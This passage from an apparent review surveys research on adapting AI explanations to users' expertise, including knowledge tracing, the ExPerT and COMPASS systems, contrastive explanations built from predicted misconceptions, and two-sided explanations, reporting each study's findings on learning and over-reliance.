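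Testing gives better evidence of knowledge. Suppose a used-car assistant has to decide whether to explain what a timing belt does. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that the user already knows, and asks her a multiple-choice question. Someone who doesn't know has a 0.2 chance of guessing right. Someone who does know has a 0.1 chance of slipping and answering wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability after each possible answer:

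$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{right answer}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82$$

$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{wrong answer}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.05}{0.45} \approx 0.11$$

In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 50 know what a timing belt does, and 45 of those 50 answer correctly. Of the 50 who don't know, 10 guess correctly. People who know therefore give 45 of the 55 right answers (82%) but only 5 of the 45 wrong ones (11%).

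The new probability becomes the starting point for the next question. A second right answer would raise it from 0.82 to 0.95, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.36. A right answer raises the estimate less when guessing is easier. On a true-or-false question, where the chance of guessing correctly is 0.5, one right answer raises the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.64.

Tutoring software uses this method, called knowledge tracing, and usually adds a chance that the user learns along the way. Suppose the estimate is 0.11 after a wrong answer. If the assistant then gives an explanation that teaches the concept to 30% of those who didn't know it, the estimate rises to 0.38. The system can keep a separate estimate for every concept, so it needn't label anyone a novice or an expert. But someone has to write the questions, and a person who wants to know whether to buy a car may not be willing to take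 a quiz first.

### Inferring knowledge from queries and typing

Designers have therefore looked for clues in users' ordinary behavior. Li and colleagues describe AthosMail, a speech-operated email system from 2004 that estimated expertise from how often users asked for help, interrupted the system or failed to respond in time. A system can update its estimate from any such clue in the same way as from a test answer, provided the clue is more common among people who know the subject than among people who don't.

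*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) estimates a user's expertise from the wording of a query and the way the user typed it. The software records how long the user holds each key, the gaps between keystrokes, how often the user deletes and how fast they type, and summarises these for each word. An expert is expected to type "multilevel queue scheduling" smoothly, while a beginner hesitates over it. A language model receives the query, the typing data and ten of the user's earlier queries, each with the user's rating of their own expertise. It then assigns the new query one of five levels, from novice to expert.

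The researchers tested ExPerT on 1,270 queries from 40 students of chemistry, computer science and business, who used a chatbot for tasks in all three subjects. Its estimates differed from the students' own ratings by 0.40 levels on average, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method. But students rated themselves novices on 651 of the queries, so a system that always estimated "novice" would also have beaten the earlier method, with an average error of about 0.95 levels.

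Typing predicted users' levels less accurately than wording did, with an average error of 0.79 levels for typing alone and 0.49 for wording alone. Much of the information probably came from the ten earlier ratings. In one example, the model kept a chemistry query at "beginner" partly because the user's previous queries had that label. Accuracy dropped when the rated queries came from other people. A new user would have to rate herself several times before the system could do this well, so the method relies partly on asking users what they know. The researchers had no test score for each query, so they measured accuracy against what students thought they knew. Slow typing can also come from tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment.

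A clue to expertise that works in one setting can mislead in another. Li and colleagues first analysed 1,198 queries from inside the company and found that experts used more jargon than intermediate users. They then ran a study in which people used the assistant to answer exam questions, and there novices used more technical terms than experts, an average of 1.97 per query against 1.22. Novices' queries were also about twice as long. The novices had copied wording from the exam questions, despite instructions not to. A language model that judged expertise from the queries rated the novices above the experts (0.67 against 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 2). If the assistant had relied on these clues, it would have given novices the shortest and most technical answers. Li and colleagues avoided this only because they had fixed the profiles by job role.

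Knowledge also changes within a session. Park and colleagues found that students' ratings of their own expertise varied between subjects and between topics in the same subject. Some raised their rating as a topic became familiar, and others lowered it when they met an unexpected concept. A profile set at the start of a conversation can be out of date by the end, particularly if the explanations have helped the user learn.

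### Changing the explanation

The table shows one invented piece of used-car advice, written for two readers.

| For a novice | For an expert |
|---|---|
| The price is about £700 too high. This engine has a timing belt, which keeps its moving parts in step, much as a chain makes a bicycle's wheel turn with the pedals. The belt needs replacing at 100,000 miles, and if it snaps it can wreck the engine. This car has done 98,000 miles, and the seller has no receipt for a new belt. A garage would charge about £700 to fit one. (1) Ask the seller for proof of a new belt. (2) If there is none, offer £700 less. | About £700 over. 98k miles, cambelt due at 100k, no proof of a change. |

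Both versions make the same recommendation for the same reason. The novice's version explains the technical term, adds a comparison with a bicycle and ends with numbered steps. The expert's version uses the trade name for the belt and leaves out two steps of the argument that a car dealer can supply herself: a worn belt can destroy the engine, and a new one costs £700. A novice who reads the short version can't tell whether a missing receipt is worth £700 or nothing, so she can't check the advice.

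Some experimental evidence supports matching vocabulary to the user. Li and colleagues cite work by Janarthanam and Lemon in which a system adapted its technical terms to what users knew and helped them succeed at an assembly task.

With language models, designers usually make these changes through written instructions. For novices, Li and colleagues told the model to avoid jargon, give more detail and step-by-step directions, and use tables where they help. For experts, they told it to give deeper knowledge in fewer words and allowed jargon. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) built COMPASS, a system that explains work plans for teams of robots and people. It fills in blanks in a standard instruction to set the level of detail (high or summary), the tone (formal or casual) and the format (paragraph, list of steps or bullet points).

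The model may not follow these instructions well. Li and colleagues found that the assistant's answers became easier or harder to read as instructed 53% of the time with the original instructions, and 76% of the time after the researchers had searched for better wording. In the COMPASS study, 12 of the 19 people who received a construction-plan explanation written "in high detail" described it as a summary. Five computer scientists then sorted 72 of the explanations by intended audience. They recognised those meant for non-experts only 37% of the time for a construction plan and 23% for a farming plan. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that technical terms such as "Pareto optimality" remained in the text, which would make it hard for non-experts to follow even in a casual tone.

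### Choosing when the estimate is uncertain

To decide whether to explain something, the assistant needs both the probability that the user already knows it and an estimate of how bad each possible mistake would be. Explaining timing belts to a dealer takes a few seconds of her time, but leaving the explanation out for a novice may make her unable to judge the advice at all. If the second mistake is five times as bad as the first, the assistant should leave the explanation out only when the probability that the user knows is above five sixths, or about 0.83. In the earlier example, the probability is 0.82 after one right answer, which is slightly too low, and 0.95 after a second, which is high enough.

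COMPASS makes such choices with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true situation is hidden. Here, the hidden situation is the user's level of attention and understanding. The system keeps a probability for each level and picks the detail, tone and format with the highest expected reward. The reward depends on how often users with the same profile have accepted explanations of that kind, and it is lower if the style seems a poor match for the user's current state.

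In an illustrative scenario from Vázquez and colleagues, AI experts have accepted 29 explanations written as paragraphs and rejected 8. The system adds one to each count, so that a few early reactions don't push the estimate to an extreme, and gets an acceptance rate of 30 out of 39, or 77%. After more feedback the counts are 34 and 57, the estimate drops to 38%, and the system switches from paragraphs to a list of steps. Later, a separate program predicts that an expert is tired after a long day, and COMPASS shortens the text. The researchers assumed such a program would be available and did not build one.

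This design rewards explanations that users accept. If people accept explanations they find pleasant to read, COMPASS will produce more of those, whether or not anyone understands the plan better. A system could use test answers instead of acceptances and otherwise work the same way, but it would need to ask users questions.

### The expertise reversal effect

Findings in educational psychology suggest that one explanation won't suit everyone. Guidance that helps novices can hinder experts, which is called the expertise reversal effect. The usual account attributes this to the limits of working memory. Guidance saves novices from having to search for each step, but experts already have their own way of organising the problem, so they spend effort reading the extra guidance and reconciling it with what they know, without learning anything new.

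For AI explanations, the effect predicts a crossover, in which novices should do better on the same test with the full explanation and experts with the short one. If the full explanation merely helps experts less, without harming them, a designer can give it to everyone and doesn't need a user model.

Schott and colleagues looked for this crossover in people's ratings. They randomly assigned 251 people to one of four versions of a chatbot that recommends laptop specifications. The plainest version gave only technical figures, such as the amount of memory to look for. Another added a label such as "mid-range", a third added a sentence explaining what each part does, and the last added both. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

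| Version | Novices: "I learned new information" | Experts: "I learned new information" | Novices: right amount of information | Experts: right amount of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures only | 2.86 | 2.87 | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Figures and labels | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.67 | 3.25 |
| Figures and explanations | 3.73 | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.69 |
| All three | 3.97 | 3.20 | 3.91 | 3.96 |

Novices felt they had learned more from the versions with explanations. They also rated labels alone as less helpful (2.97 out of 5) than explanations alone (3.88) or the two together (4.20). Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between versions, although the researchers had expected experts to prefer the bare figures. Their average ratings were highest for the version with the most text. Schott and colleagues conclude that designers should give everyone the full version.

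That is reasonable advice for a chatbot that adds one sentence per laptop part, which an expert can skip, but the study provides little evidence about longer explanations. Its "experts" were ordinary shoppers who had rated their own knowledge at 5 or above. The study also recorded only how people felt about the information, while the reversal effect concerns how well they perform, and an expert might rate a long explanation highly but still miss the most important line.

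Bahel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Conati and colleagues in which students used a tutoring program with or without explanations of its hints. Tests showed that students low in conscientiousness learned more with the explanations, while those high in it learned more without them. This shows that the same explanation can help one group and hold back another, but the groups differed in a personality trait, so it isn't evidence about expertise.

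### What happened when people used these systems

Experiments on tailoring explanations to users have measured very different things. One system in the table, the chatbot in *Towards a Deeper Understanding* by Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, leaves the tailoring to the user. It explains an AI's predictions and supplies background knowledge about the subject when asked.

| Study | People | Basis for fitting the explanation | What the researchers measured |
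|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 40, of whom 16 returned for a follow-up | Expertise on each query | Satisfaction, with a short quiz after each task |
| Vázquez and colleagues | 32 | Detail, tone and format chosen by the user | Ratings and felt understanding |
| Schott and colleagues | 251 | None (random versions, compared for novices and experts) | Ratings, including felt learning |
| Li and colleagues | 13 | Job role | Exam scores with the AI's help, workload and ratings |
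| Bahel and colleagues | 36 | Two personality traits | Tested learning, felt understanding and ratings |
| Feustel and colleagues | 80 | The user's own requests | Agreement with right and wrong predictions |

None of them counted how often people accepted or rejected wrong advice. Feustel and colleagues came closest by asking people how much they agreed with an AI that was systematically wrong.

People seem to like answers fitted to their level. In the study by Park and colleagues, average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for ordinary answers and 4.36 for answers written for the level the students had given themselves. In the follow-up, the 16 returning students rated three answers to each of their own earlier queries. Ordinary answers scored 3.59, answers based on students' own ratings 4.01, and answers based on ExPerT's estimates 3.98. The last two did not differ significantly, so the errors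 in ExPerT's estimates reduced satisfaction little. Tailoring also raised satisfaction little on queries where students had called themselves intermediate (3.66 for ordinary answers, 3.67 with their own rating and 3.83 with ExPerT's), perhaps because ordinary chatbot answers already suit that level.

Letting people specify the explanation they want does not reliably produce one they rate higher. In the COMPASS study, participants read an explanation of a plan, chose the detail, tone and format they would prefer, and got a second explanation written to those preferences. They rated all three features both times. For the construction plan, 16 of the non-experts' 39 ratings went up and 13 went down. Among AI experts, 21 of 45 went up and 10 went down. Among the four participants from finance and management, 3 of 12 went up and 7 went down. Most people reported that the second explanation helped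 them understand the plan better, but they were reading about the same plan for the second time, and the study did not test their understanding.

Li and colleagues measured performance as well as ratings. Participants answered two sets of eight certification questions about the software, one with the ordinary assistant and one with the personalised version, with ten minutes for each set. The researchers recruited 16 people but dropped three experts who never used the assistant. On questions where participants consulted the assistant, they scored 58.1% with the ordinary version and 62.0% with the personalised one. Novices and experts did better with the personalised version, while the four intermediate users did worse. With 13 people, all of these differences could easily be due to chance.

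The participants' accounts of how they reached their answers are more informative. Excluding questions they could already answer, they reported getting the answer directly from the ordinary assistant 47% of the time and from the personalised one 23% of the time. With the personalised assistant, they more often worked the answer out from the response (35% against 18%), but they also guessed more often (42% against 35%). Li and colleagues suggest that personalisation may encourage deeper thinking. The longer responses may also have made the answer harder to find. Participants rated the personalised assistant as slightly more helpful, but harder to understand, more frustrating and more mentally demanding.

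Time pressure probably explains part of this. Four of the novices later compared pairs of responses to their own queries without a time limit, and they preferred the personalised response in 79% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the quality they were judging. A system therefore can't choose the length of an explanation from an estimate of the user's knowledge alone, because a novice with ten minutes for eight questions may want the expert's version. The study also couldn't show whether personalisation reduces over-reliance, because participants saw little wrong advice. When choosing the exam questions, the researchers had removed those that the assistant did not help them answer correctly.

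### Learning more, or agreeing more

Park and colleagues gave students a short quiz after each task, but every student had seen both ordinary and personalised answers, so the scores couldn't be used to compare how much each kind taught them. Among these studies, only Bahel and colleagues used tests to compare how much people learned with and without personalisation. Their tutoring program teaches a method for solving puzzles with constraints and gives hints about how to use its tools. In the original version, students had to click a button to see why they had received a hint. In the personalised version, the first page of the explanation appeared alongside the hint, and students who closed it within 27 seconds saw a message encouraging them to read on. All the students in the experiment were low in need for cognition and conscientiousness. The personalised group had 20 students, after excluding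 three who received no hints, and the comparison group had 16.

Students took a test before and after using the program. The personalised group made 0.7 of the largest possible improvement, and the other group made 0.2 (p < 0.001). The personalised group also spent longer looking at the explanations, 34 seconds per hint against 7. Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the explanation automatically, because seven of the ten students who saw the message dismissed it.

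This is strong evidence that the change helped these students, although the gap is so large for such a small intervention that the experiment needs repeating. It is weaker evidence for personalisation, because the experiment included nobody high in the two traits. Automatic explanations might have helped those students just as much, and then the program wouldn't need a personality test. The main reason to think otherwise is the earlier finding that highly conscientious students learned less with explanations. It is also unclear how explaining the program's choice of hints would teach students to solve puzzles. Perhaps students who saw a reason for a hint were more willing to follow it. Schott and colleagues cite an experiment on the first kind of tailoring, to what people know, in which Higuchi and Inaba improved readers' understanding of news articles by fitting suggested questions to their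 comprehension.

Giving people knowledge they lack can also make them agree with an AI that is wrong. Feustel and colleagues had 80 people discuss predictions about loan applications and diabetes risk with their chatbot. For half of them, the AI was trained on data with every label reversed, so it tended to reject good loan applicants and approve bad ones. The researchers expected background knowledge to expose these mistakes. In the loan task, people who had asked for background knowledge rated their agreement with the wrong AI at 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.30 for people who hadn't (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple comparisons). In the diabetes task, the two groups agreed with the wrong AI about equally (3.12 and 3.13), and the effect across both tasks combined was not significant.

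The loan result rests on 13 conversations with background knowledge and 27 without. The researchers compared people who had asked for this knowledge with people who had not, and those who asked may have been more inclined to agree with the AI from the start. Still, one plausible reason for the result is that the background knowledge explained why a feature such as savings matters for a loan. Savings matter even when the AI has their effect backwards, so the information makes a wrong prediction look well founded without helping anyone check it.

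The background knowledge may also have drawn people away from asking what would have changed the prediction, which was a more useful question. People asked it in 71% of conversations when the background knowledge was unavailable, but in only 36% when it was available. With the reversed AI, the answer could have revealed the mistake, for example by showing that an applicant would get the loan if she had less in the bank.

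## Does addressing a user's likely mistake teach more than a standard explanation?

A system can also fit an explanation to the mistake a user is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) predicted which wrong answer a layperson would probably choose and explained why the AI's choice was better. People who saw these explanations later did better on their own than people who saw one-sided explanations, but they accepted wrong advice just as often.

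### Why this rather than that?

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton points out that "why did this happen?" often means "why did this happen rather than that?" The right answer depends on the alternative, which he calls the foil. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but it doesn't explain why India has a famine when other countries with the same drought don't. The government's failure to store food might. Lipton says the explanation must name a cause that made the difference. For example, if a scholar goes to Monash University rather than Oxford, an invitation from Monash explains his choice only if Oxford didn't invite him too.

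People often leave the foil unstated, so the person answering has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all.

An explanation that covers only the AI's recommendation can fail to address what the user misunderstands. If an AI recommends medicine A to a doctor who expected medicine B, a list of A's merits teaches her little when B shares most of them. Drawing on Tim Miller's survey of social-science research, Buçinca and colleagues give two reasons to expect more from a contrastive explanation of why the AI chose A instead of B. The option the doctor expected, called the foil, reveals what she believes, and so where her knowledge falls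 short. The explanation can also be shorter, because it leaves out whatever the two options have in common.

Research on correcting false beliefs gives some support to the idea that addressing a user's likely mistake teaches more. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites a study by Rich and colleagues in which people revised misconceptions more successfully when they got a refutation with a supporting explanation than when they were only told they were wrong.

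### From a likely mistake to an explanation

Participants in the experiment chose the best of seven exercises for each of several fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62 and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates. The one-sided explanation lists the ways pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility.

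Four modules produce the contrastive explanation. The task model scores how well each exercise suits the person:

$$\text{score}(\text{person}, \text{exercise}) = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_7 g_7$$

The seven values of g describe how well an exercise fits a person. Two are penalties, one for being too hard and one for being too easy. Three record whether the exercise serves the person's goals (cardiovascular fitness, muscle or flexibility), and two record whether it matches her preferences for indoor or outdoor and solo or group exercise. The weights, w, determine how much each value matters. To find them, the researchers had an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, rank exercises for 12 fictional people. They then fitted the weights to predict which of two exercises the expert would prefer.

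The human model uses the same formula with different weights, which the researchers fitted to 100 choices made by 20 laypeople. The foil is the exercise that scores highest with the laypeople's weights, leaving out the AI's choice:

$$\text{foil} = \underset{\text{exercise} \neq \text{AI's choice}}{\arg\max} \; \text{score}_{\text{lay}}(\text{person}, \text{exercise})$$

The contrast module then compares the AI's choice with the foil on each of the seven points, using the expert's weights:

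$$\Delta_i = w_i^{\text{expert}} \, g_i(\text{AI's choice}) - w_i^{\text{expert}} \, g_i(\text{foil})$$

A positive difference means that the AI's choice is better on that point, and a negative one means that the foil is better.

In the researchers' example, someone wants to lose weight, the AI recommends running, and the foil is pilates. The table adds invented numbers, a preference for exercising indoors, and the assumption that the two exercises are otherwise equal.

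| | Cardiovascular goal | Indoor preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of running (g) | 1 | 0 | |
| Fit of pilates (g) | −1 | 1 | |
| Running, with the expert's weights (2 and 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pilates, with the expert's weights | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Difference (running minus pilates) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Running, with laypeople's weights (0.5 and 2) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pilates, with laypeople's weights | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

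The expert's weights favour running, while laypeople's favour pilates because laypeople care more about staying indoors. The differences show that running is better for the cardiovascular goal and pilates for the indoor preference.

The presentation module, which uses the language model GPT-4, turns this into prose. It also adds facts missing from the scores, that cardiovascular exercise helps people lose weight and that running provides it but pilates doesn't. One of the researchers read all the explanations and found no major errors except that the model sometimes mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences.

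This system predicts which mistake people will make, but not why they make it. Both models start from the same correct description of each exercise, so the human model can represent a mistake only as giving some factor too much or too little weight. It can't represent a false belief, though someone might choose pilates because she mistakenly thinks it is good cardiovascular exercise. The explanation could still correct her, but only if GPT-4 happened to mention the relevant fact.

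### What participants learned

The researchers recruited 800 American adults online and analysed the results of 628, after excluding people who answered too quickly, took very long over a question or showed other signs of not engaging. Everyone chose exercises for five fictional people without help, then for 14 more, and then for another five without help. The groups differed only in what they saw during the middle 14. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide when and how it went wrong, and it was right on ten of the 14.

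One group had no AI, and a second saw one-sided explanations. A third saw contrastive explanations with predicted foils, and a fourth saw them in the same format with randomly chosen foils. The fifth group answered first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's choice was better than their own. If they had already chosen the AI's answer, they saw a one-sided explanation.

The table shows averages adjusted for scores on the first five questions. The group sizes follow from the degrees of freedom in the paper's statistical tests.

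| Group | People | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Accuracy during the 14 tasks | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 87 | 0.32 | about 0.3 | – |
| One-sided explanation | 138 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 125 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 146 | 0.41 | not reported | 0.54 |
| Contrastive, user's own answer as foil | 132 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

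People who had seen predicted foils later scored 0.4 of a question higher on a five-question test than people who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The difference is 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.60, so the true effect could be anything from very small to fairly large. Predicted foils did not measurably reduce accuracy during the 14 assisted tasks.

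One-sided explanations may have taught people something. The group that saw them scored 0.07 higher than the group without AI, a gap nearly as large as the 0.08 between one-sided explanations and predicted foils. The 0.07 difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the group without AI was the smallest, which made a difference harder to detect. However, the researchers excluded people with accuracy below 20% only from the four groups that had AI, which may have made those groups look better by comparison.

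Participants couldn't tell how much they had learned. Across the groups with AI, learning did not correlate with how competent people felt, and it had a very weak negative correlation with how much they enjoyed the task (r = −0.09). People who felt closer to the AI (a rating that included trust) tended to over-rely on it more (r = 0.22). Predicted and random foils both made people feel freer in their choices than one-sided explanations did, and none of these ratings would have given a designer a reason to prefer predicted foils to random ones.

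The benefit may also depend on how open-minded the user is. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure actively open-minded thinking, which is people's willingness to weigh new evidence against their existing beliefs. With predicted foils, high scorers on the questionnaire reached 0.52 on the final test and low scorers reached 0.42 (p = 0.01). With one-sided explanations, the two groups reached 0.40 and 0.38. This suggests that predicted foils mostly helped open-minded people, though the researchers did not report testing whether the gap between high and low scorers differed by explanation type. Need for cognition made no significant difference, which is one more reason to doubt it as a basis for tailoring.

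### Why over-reliance did not fall

When the AI was wrong, people given one-sided explanations and people given predicted foils both chose its answer 58% of the time. That rate probably includes many mistakes people would have made anyway, because the researchers chose as the AI's mistake the wrong answer that the human model rated most likely. Even so, wrong advice reduced accuracy on these questions from 29% for people working alone to 14% for participants with AI.

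Buçinca and colleagues had thought that showing a second option might reduce over-reliance, as it had in some earlier studies. They suggest that it didn't because the foil was an even worse choice than the AI's wrong answer, so people compared two bad options and took the better one. The procedure guaranteed only that the predicted foil was wrong and that laypeople were less likely to choose it. But since both options were wrong, comparing them couldn't lead anyone to the right answer.

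Naming the foil may even have led people away from the correct answer. In this experiment, when the AI's answer was wrong, the foil was wrong too. Participants who rejected the AI's choice were more likely to pick the foil if they had seen it named. They picked random foils about as often as predicted ones, so just mentioning an option seems to make people consider it.

Outside the laboratory, the foil would sometimes be right. The human model gave the same answer as the expert's model for 60% of new fictional people, so laypeople's favourite answer could well be correct when a real AI system made a mistake. The explanation would still give reasons against that answer.

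The results for the group that answered first suggest how better foils might affect over-reliance. These participants' own answers served as foils, and some of those answers must have been right when the AI was wrong. Yet over-reliance in this group was 59%, which poor foils don't easily explain. The rate is also surprising because answering first usually reduces over-reliance. The researchers suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is especially persuasive. If so, a better foil won't reduce over-reliance as long as the explanation argues only for the AI's choice, but an explanation that argued for both answers might.

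Learning also didn't stop people from over-relying on the AI when it was wrong. The AI's mistakes came at random points in the 14 tasks, so people may not have learned enough by the time they saw them. And they learned which exercise suits whom rather than when this AI makes mistakes.

### Was it the likely mistake that made the difference?

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that contrastive explanations with predicted foils taught more than one-sided explanations. It gives much weaker evidence that predicting people's mistakes was the reason, because the contrastive explanations also named a second option, included what many people would choose, and covered only the points of difference.

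The group with random foils also saw all of these features but scored 0.41, barely above the 0.39 for one-sided explanations, which suggests that the format alone did little. But the difference between predicted and random foils was not significant (0.47 against 0.41, p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs, so the difference might be larger in a field such as medicine, where a random treatment would often be absurd.

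People who saw their own answers as foils scored 0.43, not significantly different from people who saw predicted foils or one-sided explanations. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because if an explanation teaches by correcting the user's mistake, the best foil should be the answer the user gave. People who saw their own answers did learn during the task, since their first answers improved, while those of people without AI did not improve overall. But they also felt less competent and less free than people who saw predicted foils, so being corrected after every mistake may have discouraged them. Or perhaps any tempting alternative works as a foil if it makes the deciding feature stand out, whether or not it was the user's own mistake.

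A simpler system could test that last idea by using the AI's second choice as the foil instead of modelling laypeople. The researchers calculated that this would produce the same foil as their human model about 63% of the time, but they did not test it on participants. If the simpler system taught just as much, nobody would need to collect data on human mistakes.

The result has other limits. The final test came straight after the assisted tasks, so the gain may have faded within days. The participants were online workers doing one task, which involved many facts they could learn from a sentence or two. Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in tasks such as hiring, where such facts are sparser. The facts in the explanations were also meant to be true even when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers raise the risk that an AI that supported its mistakes with false claims might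 teach those claims just as effectively, but they did not test this.

### Predicting one person's mistake

The experiment used one human model for every participant, even though laypeople's choices varied a good deal. The model correctly predicted which of two exercises a layperson would prefer only 69% of the time, so many participants must have seen an explanation of someone else's mistake. Buçinca and colleagues think a model of each individual would teach more. Their experiment gives this idea mixed support. Using a person's own answer as the foil makes it fully personal, but the people who got these foils also saw the explanation later.

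Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a version with personal foils by October 2026. The closest related work is *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which presents SENSEI, a system that infers a user's misconceptions from how they carry out a long task. It then makes the smallest set of suggestions that should correct them. Although SENSEI was trained only on simulated users with one misconception each, it could also separate several that overlapped. In a study with people, it corrected 90% of their misconceptions and improved their performance. SENSEI addresses the weakness in the exercise system because it tries to identify the false belief behind a mistake. But the 90% correction rate doesn't measure how much more people learned than they would have from a one-sided explanation.

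Another approach is to infer the foil from the user's question. Besch and Gerstenberg had 200 people read 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. Some then chose what a person asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind, for instance why she hadn't turned on the air conditioning. Others said what they had expected to happen, or what could have happened instead. The chosen foils correlated more strongly with what could have happened instead (r = 0.82) than with what people had expected beforehand (r = 0.58). This may matter for the exercise system, because its human model predicts what people would choose before they see the AI's advice, and a different alternative may come to mind once they have seen it.

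Language models did not reliably pick people's most common foil. GPT-5.2, since superseded, picked it in 10 of the 15 scenes, and the older Llama-3.1-70B did so in 12. Guessing among the three options per scene would match it in about five. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people talking to chatbots may have to state the foil themselves.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) gives designers the same advice. BDI agents are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Contrastive explanations of their behaviour were shorter than full ones, and people who read them reported more trust and better understanding, although these were self-ratings rather than test results.

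## Does showing arguments for and against reduce over-reliance?

The contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment gave reasons only for the AI's choice, and they did not reduce over-reliance. A two-sided explanation also gives reasons for the alternative, or reasons why the advice may be wrong. Psychologists studied the effects of hearing both sides long before AI advice existed, and their results suggest why two-sided explanations might work and how they could backfire.

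### Both sides before AI

During the Second World War, the US Army wanted its soldiers to expect a long fight against Japan. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, who published the Army's experiments in 1949, compared two radio programmes that both predicted a long war. One gave only reasons for expecting a long war, while the other also mentioned reasons to expect a short one. The programmes were about equally persuasive overall, but the two-sided one worked better on men who had expected a short war and on men who had finished high school, while the one-sided one worked better on men who already expected a long war and on those with less schooling.

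These experiments measured whether soldiers were persuaded, not whether their beliefs were accurate. Japan surrendered within months, so the two-sided programme was better at convincing educated soldiers of a false claim. An AI system that keeps its recommendation but mentions a few objections resembles that programme. The objections might make readers more critical, but they might also make the advice seem fair-minded and so easier to accept.

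In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. People are usually overconfident on such questions. Writing down a reason against their answer brought their estimates closer to their real accuracy, but writing down a reason for it made no difference, perhaps because people think of supporting reasons anyway.

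In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies with opposite findings on whether it deters murder. People tend to find fault with whichever study contradicts their views, and telling the students to be fair did little to change this. It helped more to have them ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

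The participants in these later experiments had to think of contrary reasons themselves. A two-sided explanation supplies those reasons, which helps people who wouldn't have thought of any. But readers can skim the reasons or judge them badly.

### Fact-checking with two arguments

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested two-sided explanations with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time and far weaker than current models. Eighty people from an online panel each judged 20 claims, half of which were true. The claims were hard to check because their writers had tried to fool other people, and because checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

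The researchers put 16 people in each of five groups. The first group saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program. The third group saw ChatGPT's verdict and a one-sided explanation with the claims, and the fourth saw the verdict, the explanation and the passages. The fifth group saw two short ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT wrote all its explanations from the retrieved passages, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

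The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly. Figures marked "about" are averages of the next two columns, weighted by ChatGPT's accuracy. D-prime is calculated from the group averages. It compares people's answers with ChatGPT's verdicts, even in groups that never saw the verdicts.

| Group | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
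| Claims only | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Passages | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | about 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Two-sided explanation | about 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

People who read one-sided explanations were as accurate as people who read the passages, and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, those who read the explanations were right only 35% of the time, less often than people who had no help.

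Two-sided explanations raised that figure to 56% (p = 0.009). They also lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims ChatGPT got right (p = 0.008). D-prime barely differed between the two kinds of explanation (0.74 and 0.76). As with design B in the invented example at the start, people who read both arguments agreed with ChatGPT less often but were no better at telling when it was right. Two-sided explanations did no better than the Wikipedia passages, whether ChatGPT was right or wrong.

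Participants' comments help explain this. In 42% of their explanations of how they decided, they said they compared the strength of the two arguments. That works only if the argument for the right answer is stronger, and ChatGPT could write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in wins. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT's supporting text repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia, which misled some participants.

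In another 27% of the comments, people said both texts pointed to the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, which in effect revealed its own answer. A better model that could defend any answer well would not provide this clue, so its two-sided explanations could be harder to judge.

### The missing verdict

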